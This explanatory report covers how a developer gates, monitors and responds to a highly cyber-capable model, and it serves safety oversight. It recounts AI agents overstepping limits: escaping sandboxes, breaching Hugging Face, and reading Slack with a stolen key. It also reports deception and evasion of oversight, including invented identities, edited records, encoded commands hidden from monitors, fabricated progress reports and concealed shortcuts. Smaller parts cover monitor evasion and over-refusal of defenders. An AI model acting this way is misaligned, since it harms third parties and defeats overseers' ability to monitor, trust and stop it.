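A person can split a harmful project into parts that each look harmless and spread them over several conversations or accounts. Refusals and ordinary classifiers are weak against this, so OpenAI also assesses the account. It can watch a suspicious account more closely, restrict what it can do or ban it. It can also switch Astra to a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher-risk, so that Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber help ordinary users get.

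Account-level enforcement is hard on people whom OpenAI flags by mistake, because they lose far more than a single answer. OpenAI calls it a "coarse tool" and acknowledges that it may flag some valuable defensive work. Businesses that build products on Astra can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return and may deter people who fear being traced. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI started its access programme for cyber defenders in February 2026 with automated identity verification, then added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. OpenAI says individual applicants must be at least 18, and it also checks that they have hardware security keys, small physical devices used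 for signing in. The keys make it harder for an attacker who can't pass the checks to take over the account of someone who did. The checks take up honest users' time, reduce their privacy, and may shut out people without the right documents. They also reveal little about intentions, since an attacker can give a real name and have a clean record.

Usage limits cap how many requests a user can make, how fast, or how long the system can work unattended. They slow down anyone who needs heavy use, such as an attacker scanning thousands of programs for flaws or trying one jailbreak after another. OpenAI similarly blocks large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents outside its vetted programme. In biology, it expects a would-be attacker to need repeated, tailored help, so cutting off that help can be useful even if one harmful answer gets through.

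Usage limits slow honest heavy users, such as a volunteer checking a large codebase, but do little against an attacker who needs only one answer or can open many accounts. Price does little to stop a serious attacker either. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, costs $40 per million tokens (word fragments) of output (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

### The dual-use problem

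Help is dual-use when it can serve both good and harmful ends. To repair software, a defender finds a flaw, checks whether an attacker could exploit it, then writes and tests a fix. An attacker needs the same first two steps. Defenders often write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program showing that an attack works, to decide which flaws to fix first, but the same program gives an attacker a head start.

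Even a finished repair can help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was and many people install updates late. OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which gives the model a description of a known flaw and the code that fixed it, then measures how close the model comes to a working attack. Astra got a perfect score, though OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training.

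If the developer uses only a request's topic to decide whether to allow exploits, it either gives them to attackers too or keeps defenders from doing part of their job. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, Astra completed only 2.4% of the proof-of-concept tasks with its standard safeguards on. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models.

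Developers can instead consider who is asking and why, as Karnofsky suggested for Magma. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for organisations joining the defenders' programme, includes a test request for a proof-of-concept exploit against a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A vetted team with the right settings may receive a working demonstration that runs only on its own machine. If the model refuses, it may instead offer a tool for detecting the flaw and advice on fixing it.

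A user's purpose is harder to verify than their identity. OpenAI requires vetted teams to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and forbids them to pass the extra abilities on to their own customers. But the model usually can't verify that a permission letter is genuine or that a team will use a finding as promised. So the developer has to rely partly on the user's word and partly on detecting misuse after granting access.

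Biology raises the same difficulty, because help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment could serve a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a weapon. OpenAI blocks such help by default and allows some of it for vetted life-sciences organisations. Unlike the cyber programme, the biology programme is not open to individuals. This excludes independent researchers, but an institution gives OpenAI more to check and someone to hold accountable.

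### How OpenAI divided access to Astra

Axios reports that OpenAI introduced two tiers of Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders, in August 2026, days after announcing that Astra might be Critical. Daybreak Blue gave defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes as trained for specialised work such as finding unknown flaws and building exploit chains.

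Astra followed on September 3. It went first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and businesses, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. The widely released version reviews code for security flaws but refuses more advanced requests, including those for proof-of-concept exploits. As planned, only a small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions at first.

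In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on proof-of-concept tasks, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on simulated attacks for testing defences. With Blue, Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, so many limits remained in place. The jump to 92% also shows that the public version's weakness at proof-of-concept tasks comes largely from its safeguards. The model still has the ability, and anyone who defeats the safeguards could use it.

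The terms later became stricter than these tests implied. By late November, OpenAI's guide listed Astra under Blue with standard safeguards, and customers needed Red for reduced refusals. The guide doesn't explain the change. It sets out the following arrangement:

| Approval | Models with reduced cyber refusals | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Business verification and internal defensive use |
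| Daybreak Red | Also GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Separate approval and enforced single sign-on |
| Daybreak Red with model approval | Also GPT-6 Cyber | By default, direct software access only from approved internet addresses |

On November 5, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research within its authorised scope (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Its extra permissions are off by default, and an administrator has to turn them on for particular users or projects. This limits what an attacker gains from taking over one account, but it makes the system complicated. An approved defender can still be refused because of a wrong project, an old access key or a setting left off.

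Tiered access lets a developer restrict one model or group of users without withdrawing the system from everyone. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* finds that Anthropic and Google also put their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access. A developer can go further and keep a whole model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### The case for broad access and the case for narrow access

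Broad access lets more people benefit, including defenders whom a developer would not think to invite. A flaw in a small open-source library can affect thousands of products, and the person maintaining it may be an unpaid volunteer. Large firms can handle business verification and single sign-on more easily than such a volunteer can. OpenAI has tried to reduce this unfairness by offering subsidised access to critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, but *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying guarantees neither funding nor access.

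If only the developer and its chosen partners can use the strongest system, they gain an advantage over everyone else, and a private company decides who can defend themselves well. OpenAI is also restricting access in jurisdictions it considers high-risk, which may keep out some attackers but leaves hospitals and water companies there with weaker tools.

Another objection to narrow access is that attackers get around the restrictions that honest people obey, using stolen accounts or other models. The strength of this objection depends on what else attackers can get. If a rival model is just as capable and easier to misuse, restricting Astra mostly hurts defenders. If Astra is several months ahead, restricting it gives defenders that time to find and repair flaws first.

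The case for narrow access is based on how much harm one user could do. OpenAI's planning scenarios for Astra include self-spreading attacks on widely used software and a major intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. When one successful attack could do that much damage, even good vetting becomes unreliable as more users are approved. Suppose one approved organisation in 1,000 is malicious or has lost control of an account. A programme with 100 members would have a roughly 10% chance of including at least one such organisation, and one with 10,000 members would include about ten.

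Narrow access is also easier to reverse, because a developer can admit more users later but can't undo an attack. This supports restricting the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe at first, while giving everyone the rest. The first users of the restricted abilities should be organisations whose security fixes protect many others, such as makers of browsers and operating systems. The developer should then widen access as those fixes reach users, because a permanent restriction would leave smaller defenders behind.

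### Keeping the weights secret

All these layers work only when people reach the model through the developer's servers. The classifiers, account checks, usage limits and tiers run as separate software, so a thief who copies the weights avoids them all and only has to train away the refusals. A thief who steals a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse requests, can skip even that step. OpenAI made versions of Astra without biology refusals to test the model's full ability. Such versions need at least as much protection as the public model, although far fewer people use them.

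OpenAI says it encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), controls who can access them, limits outgoing network traffic and looks for signs of theft. It also has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Anthropic's restricted computing clusters serve the same purpose. Encryption mainly protects stored copies, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

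Traffic limits make a model's weights harder to steal because the files are large. If the weights fill two terabytes, copying them takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second but about six months at one megabit per second. A slow connection therefore gives security staff time to notice the copying, though it won't stop an insider who carries out a disk.

The model can also threaten this security. OpenAI tested Astra on 22 targets based on the kinds of software OpenAI's internal systems use, including three programs that filter outgoing traffic. Astra broke into 10 targets, including one of the filters, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into only one target. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs alone, because further barriers surround them. Still, a barrier that held against human attackers and earlier models may not hold against the next model.

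OpenAI describes its protections only in general terms. It says it continuously runs automated tests of its network boundaries, but it doesn't publish the results. Some secrecy is reasonable because the details would help a thief, but without them the public can't judge whether the protections would stop a well-funded intelligence agency.

### Publishing the weights

A developer can also publish the model's weights. Users can then run the model on their own machines, keep their data private and adapt it to needs the developer ignored. Researchers can study it without asking permission, and no company can take away their access. Publishing the weights spreads power more widely than any access programme, and it is often the better choice for a model with no dangerous abilities.

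Publishing a dangerous model's weights has the same effect as theft, except that everyone gets a copy. Afterward, the developer can't ban a user or add a classifier when someone finds a jailbreak. The model's reported refusal rates also become poor evidence of safety, because anyone can retrain it. Before publishing the weights, the developer needs to test what the model can do after skilled people have tried to remove its safeguards.

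Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that is unsure about publishing them can offer the model through its own servers first and publish the weights a year later. Waiting delays the benefits, but it allows time to learn how people misuse the model and to repair the software it could attack. Waiting is less useful in biology, because a software update can't protect a population from a new pathogen.

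Developers sometimes argue that publishing a model's weights adds little risk because similar weights are already public. This is fair if the new model is no more dangerous than the public ones, even after retraining. But if every developer publishes something slightly more capable than the last release, the small increases can add up to a dangerous model that no one would have published in a single step. Publishing the weights of a model like Astra would be a large step, because it would permanently give everyone the exploit-building ability that OpenAI reserves for Daybreak Red customers.

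## What should be monitored while the system is in use?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can see how the model behaves there and tighten its safeguards when something goes wrong. It needs to watch three things:

- What users do with the system, because some of them will try to use it for crime or violence.
- What the system does of its own accord, because it may take harmful actions that nobody requested.
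- What the system has become able to do since release, because new tools, better prompting or fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) can bring out abilities that the original tests missed.

Watching only one of these leaves large gaps. An investigator who studies only suspicious accounts will miss an honest customer's coding agent deleting the wrong database. A monitor that catches the deletion won't reveal that the same model, given better tools, has become much better at hacking.

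### What users do

A developer can also use the classifiers that block harmful answers to identify accounts that keep asking for them. OpenAI sends accounts that reach a set level of risk to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. The review looks for patterns across conversations, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together or a gradual move towards usable instructions for a weapon. If the user looks like a legitimate researcher, OpenAI may suggest applying for vetted access instead of restricting the account.

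The best-known case of this kind is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described in a public report that November. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Its operators claimed to work for a security firm that was testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Over about ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims.

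A classifier that judged each of those requests alone had little evidence of misuse. The operation as a whole was more suspicious because it probed many unrelated organisations faster than any human team could. A developer can notice this pattern only by connecting sessions and accounts that appear separate.

OpenAI has published reports of criminals trying to automate malware campaigns with its models, and has banned accounts for suspicious activity, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. Such reports help other developers recognise the same tactics. They are poor evidence of how common misuse is, because they include only the cases the developer caught and chose to publish. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection or more willingness to publish.

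### Why most alerts are false

Harmful sessions are so rare that even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose people hold 100 million sessions with a system every day, and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 95 harmful sessions and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 flags would be correct.

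Now suppose a second check keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. About 86 real cases remain among 1,086 flags, or roughly one in 13. The second check makes human review practical, but the two checks together miss 14 of the 100 harmful sessions.

If a reviewer needs ten minutes per case, reviewing the first set of flags would take about 2,085 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and the second set would take about 23. The false-alarm rate affects this workload much more than the catch rate does. Raising the first classifier's catch rate from 95% to 99% would find four more harmful sessions a day, while halving its false-alarm rate would remove about 50,000 false flags a day.

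Given these numbers, the developer should limit automatic action to steps it can quickly reverse, such as pausing an answer for a few seconds while the second check runs. If it banned every user whom the first classifier flagged, it would ban about 1,000 honest users for each harmful one. If it banned only those whom the second check also flagged, it would still ban about 12. A person should therefore usually decide on bans. When the possible harm is severe and imminent, the developer should stop the session first and review it afterwards, provided that an honest user can get it restarted quickly.

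As with refusals and classifiers, the second check helps this much only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If both checks wrongly flag a security lecturer as an attacker, the lecturer will set off the same false alarm every week, so several flags on one account are weaker evidence than they seem.

The developer also has to find out what its monitor misses. It can plant made-up harmful sessions and count how many the monitor catches, as OpenAI does for the highest level of alert in its monitoring for misaligned actions. This is more practical than reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions, because in the example even a sample of a million would have only about a 13% chance of including any of the missed cases. But the test is only as good as the planted sessions, because real attackers may use methods that the testers haven't thought of.

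### What the system does of its own accord

OpenAI uses a separate monitor to look for misaligned actions. It first monitored the coding agents its own staff used, then extended a similar system to customers when it released Astra. The monitor, an AI model, reads the conversation, Astra's written reasoning and its actions, and looks for harmful steps that the user did not request, such as transferring sensitive data or deleting files. If a problem looks severe, the system can pause or end the conversation. In some products the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to continue.

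Businesses can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This helps because a business often knows whether the agent had permission to delete a folder, while OpenAI can only infer it from the conversation. Inside OpenAI, the most urgent alerts page its security team, and staff can stop the work. Someone also has to recognise what an alert means, and OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

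The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so harm can happen before the monitor intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. Checking every action first would prevent more harm but would slow every task. A reasonable compromise is to require prior approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting backups or publishing code.

Coverage also depends on how the customer connects to the model. Some requests reach OpenAI one at a time with nothing to link them, so the monitor can send an alert but can't follow the whole task or pause it automatically. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use has gaps too. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic when OpenAI described it, mainly in custom or local set-ups. That could still mean up to 10,000 sessions in every ten million, and unusual set-ups may well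 carry more risk.

OpenAI's internal monitor has caught agents disguising commands in an encoding that other monitors might not read, and calling more copies of themselves to get around restrictions. OpenAI concluded that the agents were too eager to finish their tasks and, at that point, had found no evidence of sabotage or of goals beyond the task. The monitor was then running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's models. A monitor that resembles the model it watches may share that model's faults or cooperate with it, so OpenAI also uses older models as monitors.

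OpenAI rates misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and level 4 covers those that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with simulated tools and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next response. Astra received 34 level 3 flags and Sol received 73, and neither received any at level 4.

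When a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. In another case, it changed a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live.

The ranking makes the flags manageable. Astra received level 1 or 2 flags on 13.62% of tasks, which would be about 136,000 flags per million tasks, far too many for people to read. There would be only about 630 level 3 flags per million tasks. Tracking the total number of low-level flags is still useful, because a sudden increase after an update would suggest that something had gone wrong.

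Astra may have behaved better than Sol partly because it suspected it was being tested. Its reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

These monitors look for faults that the developer has already thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find others. AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user became upset or frustrated, then look for anything ChatGPT did to cause it. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another,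 a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, but ChatGPT's macro deleted entire rows.

This method works best when the harm falls on the user. If the user is satisfied but someone else is harmed, the conversation may show no sign of trouble. Sheahan calls finding a possible romance scam this way a "fortunate catch", because the user's messages happened to express distress.

Developers can also misuse what their monitors find. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". If training removes only the behaviour the monitor catches, the number of alerts falls, which looks like progress, but the behaviour it misses remains. Developers should therefore look for the cause of an alert and check whether a fix also works in situations that weren't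 used in training.

### The UK institute's tests

The strongest public evidence of unrequested actions in 2026 comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July evaluation in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. AISI let the agents use the open internet to download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

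In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

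AISI discovered this partly by luck. The behaviour began on July 25, but nobody noticed until July 28, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The same behaviour might have gone unnoticed for longer without Tor. AISI had no real-time monitor of the agents' actions and is now building one.

People can reasonably disagree about how much the incident reveals about ordinary use. Errors in some prompts made agents believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules, and AISI had not told them to avoid social engineering or stay off real websites. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI cannot yet tell when, or how fully, Mythos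 5 understood that its targets were real.

AISI then tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on, in a full simulation, again with the cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%. AISI says the main limitation is that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

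In the results that AISI supplied for Astra's system card, the wording of the task greatly affected how often Astra made out-of-scope attacks. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Clear limits are therefore an easy and effective safeguard. But at the lower rate, an agent would still cross a clear limit 40 times in 10,000 difficult tasks, and customers will often write less careful instructions than AISI did.

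Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. A request for permission to do something dangerous is an unusually clear warning, but it only helps if a person sees it and the agent has to wait for the answer.

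AISI's results also conflict with OpenAI's. In OpenAI's honeypot tests, Sol often attacked the surrounding infrastructure and Astra never did, while in AISI's simulation Astra behaved worse than Sol. Both results could be correct, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target without learning to avoid them all. A developer that saw only OpenAI's result would expect Astra to need less monitoring than Sol, which is a good reason to keep monitoring a model even if it did well in tests before release.

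Developers cannot replace monitoring with asking the model what it did. In a study of cyber evaluations, AISI found that every model it tested for cheating had tried to take a shortcut that was forbidden or out of scope. The models did not reliably disclose this when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning.

### The chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Developers monitor it because it can reveal why a model did something. If a model does badly on a test of its hacking ability, its actions look the same whether it tried and failed or deliberately held back, but its reasoning may show which it was. Monitoring can also give an early warning, because a model may write down a plan to get around a restriction before trying it.

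Other problems can be detected from the model's actions alone. A command that deletes a customer's files is suspicious whatever the model wrote beforehand. OpenAI's monitor therefore reads both the reasoning and the actions. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could see the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally helped them more.

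If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning in training, the model may learn to stop writing such reasoning down while still acting on it. Developers who want to keep the written reasoning as evidence therefore try not to reward or penalise it directly.

OpenAI has found that monitoring the chain of thought is less reliable for Astra than for its predecessor. It is investigating other methods, including monitors that read patterns of activity inside the model. OpenAI also says it won't let the reliability of chain-of-thought monitoring fall below a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Outsiders will find this commitment hard to check until OpenAI says what the limit is.

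### What the system has become able to do

A developer can make a system more capable after testing without changing the model's weights. On September 29, 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents powered by the same model. An agent that works continuously can attempt longer projects than one that stops after each request, so tests of the earlier product may not cover what the new agent can do.

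Users also bring out new abilities in a model. They write software that divides a large job among many copies of it, give it specialised tools and share prompts that work. They may also pay for more computing power, and AISI has found that raising the limit on how much an agent can use changes which tasks it can solve. OpenAI therefore treats its own test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

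AISI's later tests of Astra illustrate the problem. By December 2026, AISI had tested the model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. A typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

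In some respects, the network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no security staff to respond, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. But the models' results could improve with better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding them.

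To catch such changes, the developer should repeat the tests for dangerous abilities after release, both on a fixed schedule and whenever it adds a major tool, lets agents run for longer or allows a new form of fine-tuning. It should use the best methods outsiders have published, since attackers can use them too. Each round should include some old tests so that the results can be compared with earlier rounds, but the developer will need new tests once the model solves all the old ones.

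Developers should monitor real use as well as test results. If vetted defenders start completing tasks that the model failed in testing, the developer should find out what they did differently. The people who review this evidence need the authority to change who gets access. For Astra's launch, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. If a later test reveals a new dangerous ability, the result should go back to the same people, because their decision relied on the earlier results.

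### Privacy and customers exempt from data retention

Monitoring exposes private material, including people's questions about their health and marriages and companies' unpublished code. OpenAI limits the intrusion in its internal system by letting the AI monitor read everything but showing staff only the conversations it flags. At the false-alarm rates in the earlier example, people would still read about 1,000 harmless conversations a day. Sheahan's method uses only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so it misses faults that mainly affect other users.

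Some business customers have Zero Data Retention agreements, under which OpenAI does not store their prompts and answers. OpenAI can still run its live monitor on these customers' sessions, but it can't always explain afterwards why it stopped one. Without stored conversations, a developer also can't search old sessions for a newly discovered kind of attack, and it has trouble connecting small steps that a user spreads over several weeks. An attack split up as GTG-1002's was would therefore be much harder to detect.

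The exemption is reasonable because a hospital or law firm may be unable to use the system if another company stores its records, and because stored conversations are a target for thieves. A developer can make up for some of the lost monitoring by having these customers keep their own logs and review the alerts, though this doesn't help if the customer is the one misusing the system. For the few most dangerous abilities, the developer should give access only to customers who let it keep some records for a short time, under strict rules on who can read them. Customers who can't accept this could keep using the rest of the system on the usual terms.

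### Weights run elsewhere

When other people run the model on their own machines, the developer can't read their conversations. It may know how many people downloaded the weights, but not what they did with them. It has to rely on outside evidence, such as reports from victims, modified versions that people publish, and malware that researchers find. In August 2025, according to ITPro, outside security researchers spotted a ransomware strain that used an OpenAI model. Such evidence usually arrives after someone has built or used a harmful tool.

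The developer can still track what its published model can do. It can fine-tune its own copy, try the tools that users have built for the model and publish warnings about what it finds. This won't stop anyone from using the model, but it gives defenders some notice.

Even if a developer keeps its own model closed, other companies' open models eventually catch up. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays that small, a developer that discovers a dangerous hacking ability in its system can expect to monitor most use of that ability for only a few months before similar models are running unmonitored.

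## What should happen when the system acts outside its limits?

When a monitor flags a dangerous action, the developer's staff have to respond while the system may still be running. An AI agent can do a lot of damage while people work out who is in charge. The developer should therefore decide in advance who takes each step and what they will need:

| Step | Who needs the authority | What must be ready beforehand |
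|---|---|---|
| Detect | Any employee or monitor can open an incident | One shared record of unusual behaviour |
| Decide | A named person on duty at all hours | A rule to stop when the facts are unclear |
| Stop | The person on duty, without the research team's consent | A switch that works even if the run ignores it, and a backup |
| Contain | Security staff | A list of every running copy of the model and what it can reach |
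| Investigate | People outside the team that ran the model | Logs that the model can't alter |
| Repair | A named owner for each fix | A way to recreate the failure |
| Resume | A reviewer whose own deadlines don't depend on the run | Written conditions for restarting |

The steps can overlap. Staff may have to stop a run before they know what it has done, and investigators may discover something that still needs to be contained. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best-documented example of several of these steps going wrong.

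### Two months of warning signs

The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. They could still reach Artifactory, a shared server that supplied them with software packages. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes agents that misused this server when they could not complete a task. On May 8, a training task referred to files on Google Drive that the agent could not open. The agent kept trying, and eventually attempted to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet for it.

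That attempt failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking any agent that had a missing file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. On May 26, agents used a flaw in the server, and some information from the board, to get online. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

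By June 26, agents had taken administrator control of the server during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious network scanning. The responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

Heavy use by the agents brought the server down on July 4. This time, responders found evidence of the takeover, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They put a rebuilt server online on July 6 and restarted the hacking tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Early on July 8, agents got back onto the internet through the rebuilt server.

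### The breach and its discovery

The agents suspected that Hugging Face hosted material relevant to their tests. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production servers and download four private code repositories. They went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

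Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data had been affected.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents in further tests were attacking the company's own infrastructure. Responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

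The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the company said it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI therefore discovered its responsibility only through an alert about different activity and evidence from Hugging Face, nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

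### Detecting and deciding

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem in May and June, but nobody treated them as a reason to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. When an agent breaks its limits, one team may see an infrastructure fault and another an expected result of a hacking test. Researchers and security staff should therefore send their reports to the same place, so that someone can connect them. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

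The on-call staff in June also had a good reason to stop the test despite their uncertainty, because pausing a test is cheap. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 in idle chips and staff time, and a break-in costs $10 million. If pausing would prevent the break-in, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of one is above 0.5%. Staff who already know that agents are using a server to reach other machines don't need to calculate that chance precisely.

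OpenAI's new rule follows similar reasoning. If staff receive one of the most urgent alerts and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The Next Web (2026) reports that people still carry out this process, although OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown. An automatic stop is particularly useful when nobody answers the alert, and OpenAI was already working on one for that case in August.

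OpenAI also had to monitor more of its own work. Its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the July tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. They now cover every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment with tool use for models at least as capable as Astra. Lightweight classifiers check for worrying patterns inside the model and send suspicious cases to AI reviewers. Because the classifiers may miss unfamiliar behaviour, OpenAI also sends the reviewers a random 5% of the traffic that was not flagged. If an agent misbehaved in 20 separate pieces of unflagged traffic, the reviewers would have about a 64% chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), though they would still have to recognise the problem.

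OpenAI replayed the July agents' recorded activity to see how the expanded system would have handled it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Under the new rule, staff would have had over 29 hours to spare. But OpenAI ran the replay itself after months of studying the incident, and a familiar attack is easier to recognise than a new one. Diario TI also notes that no independent validation has been published.

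### The incident of September 20

In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The Press Trust of India reported that the model had queried an outside chatbot. According to Business Today, OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

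Even so, about two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the run by hand, five times the half hour that OpenAI's rule allowed for ruling out a false alarm. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

The two incidents therefore exposed different weaknesses. In July, OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing until after the damage. In September, it was alerted promptly and had a person looking at the alert, but it had no reliable way to end the run quickly, so better monitoring would have done little to shorten those two and a half hours.

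A developer can find faults in its shutdown procedures by practising them. It should plant false emergencies in real training runs, including at night, and measure how long staff take to stop the model. Some drills should assume that the main switch has failed. The drills will waste some computing time, but without them a developer may not discover that its switch doesn't work until a real emergency.

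### How Control Room stops a model

OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs, called Control Room, on November 9, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. A job might be a training experiment, an evaluation or a large batch of data processing. The system works as follows:

1. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests a unique identity from Control Room. A job that runs AI agents must also have an approved safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that this use of the model is acceptably safe.
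2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its identity to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a researcher or monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses to produce more output.

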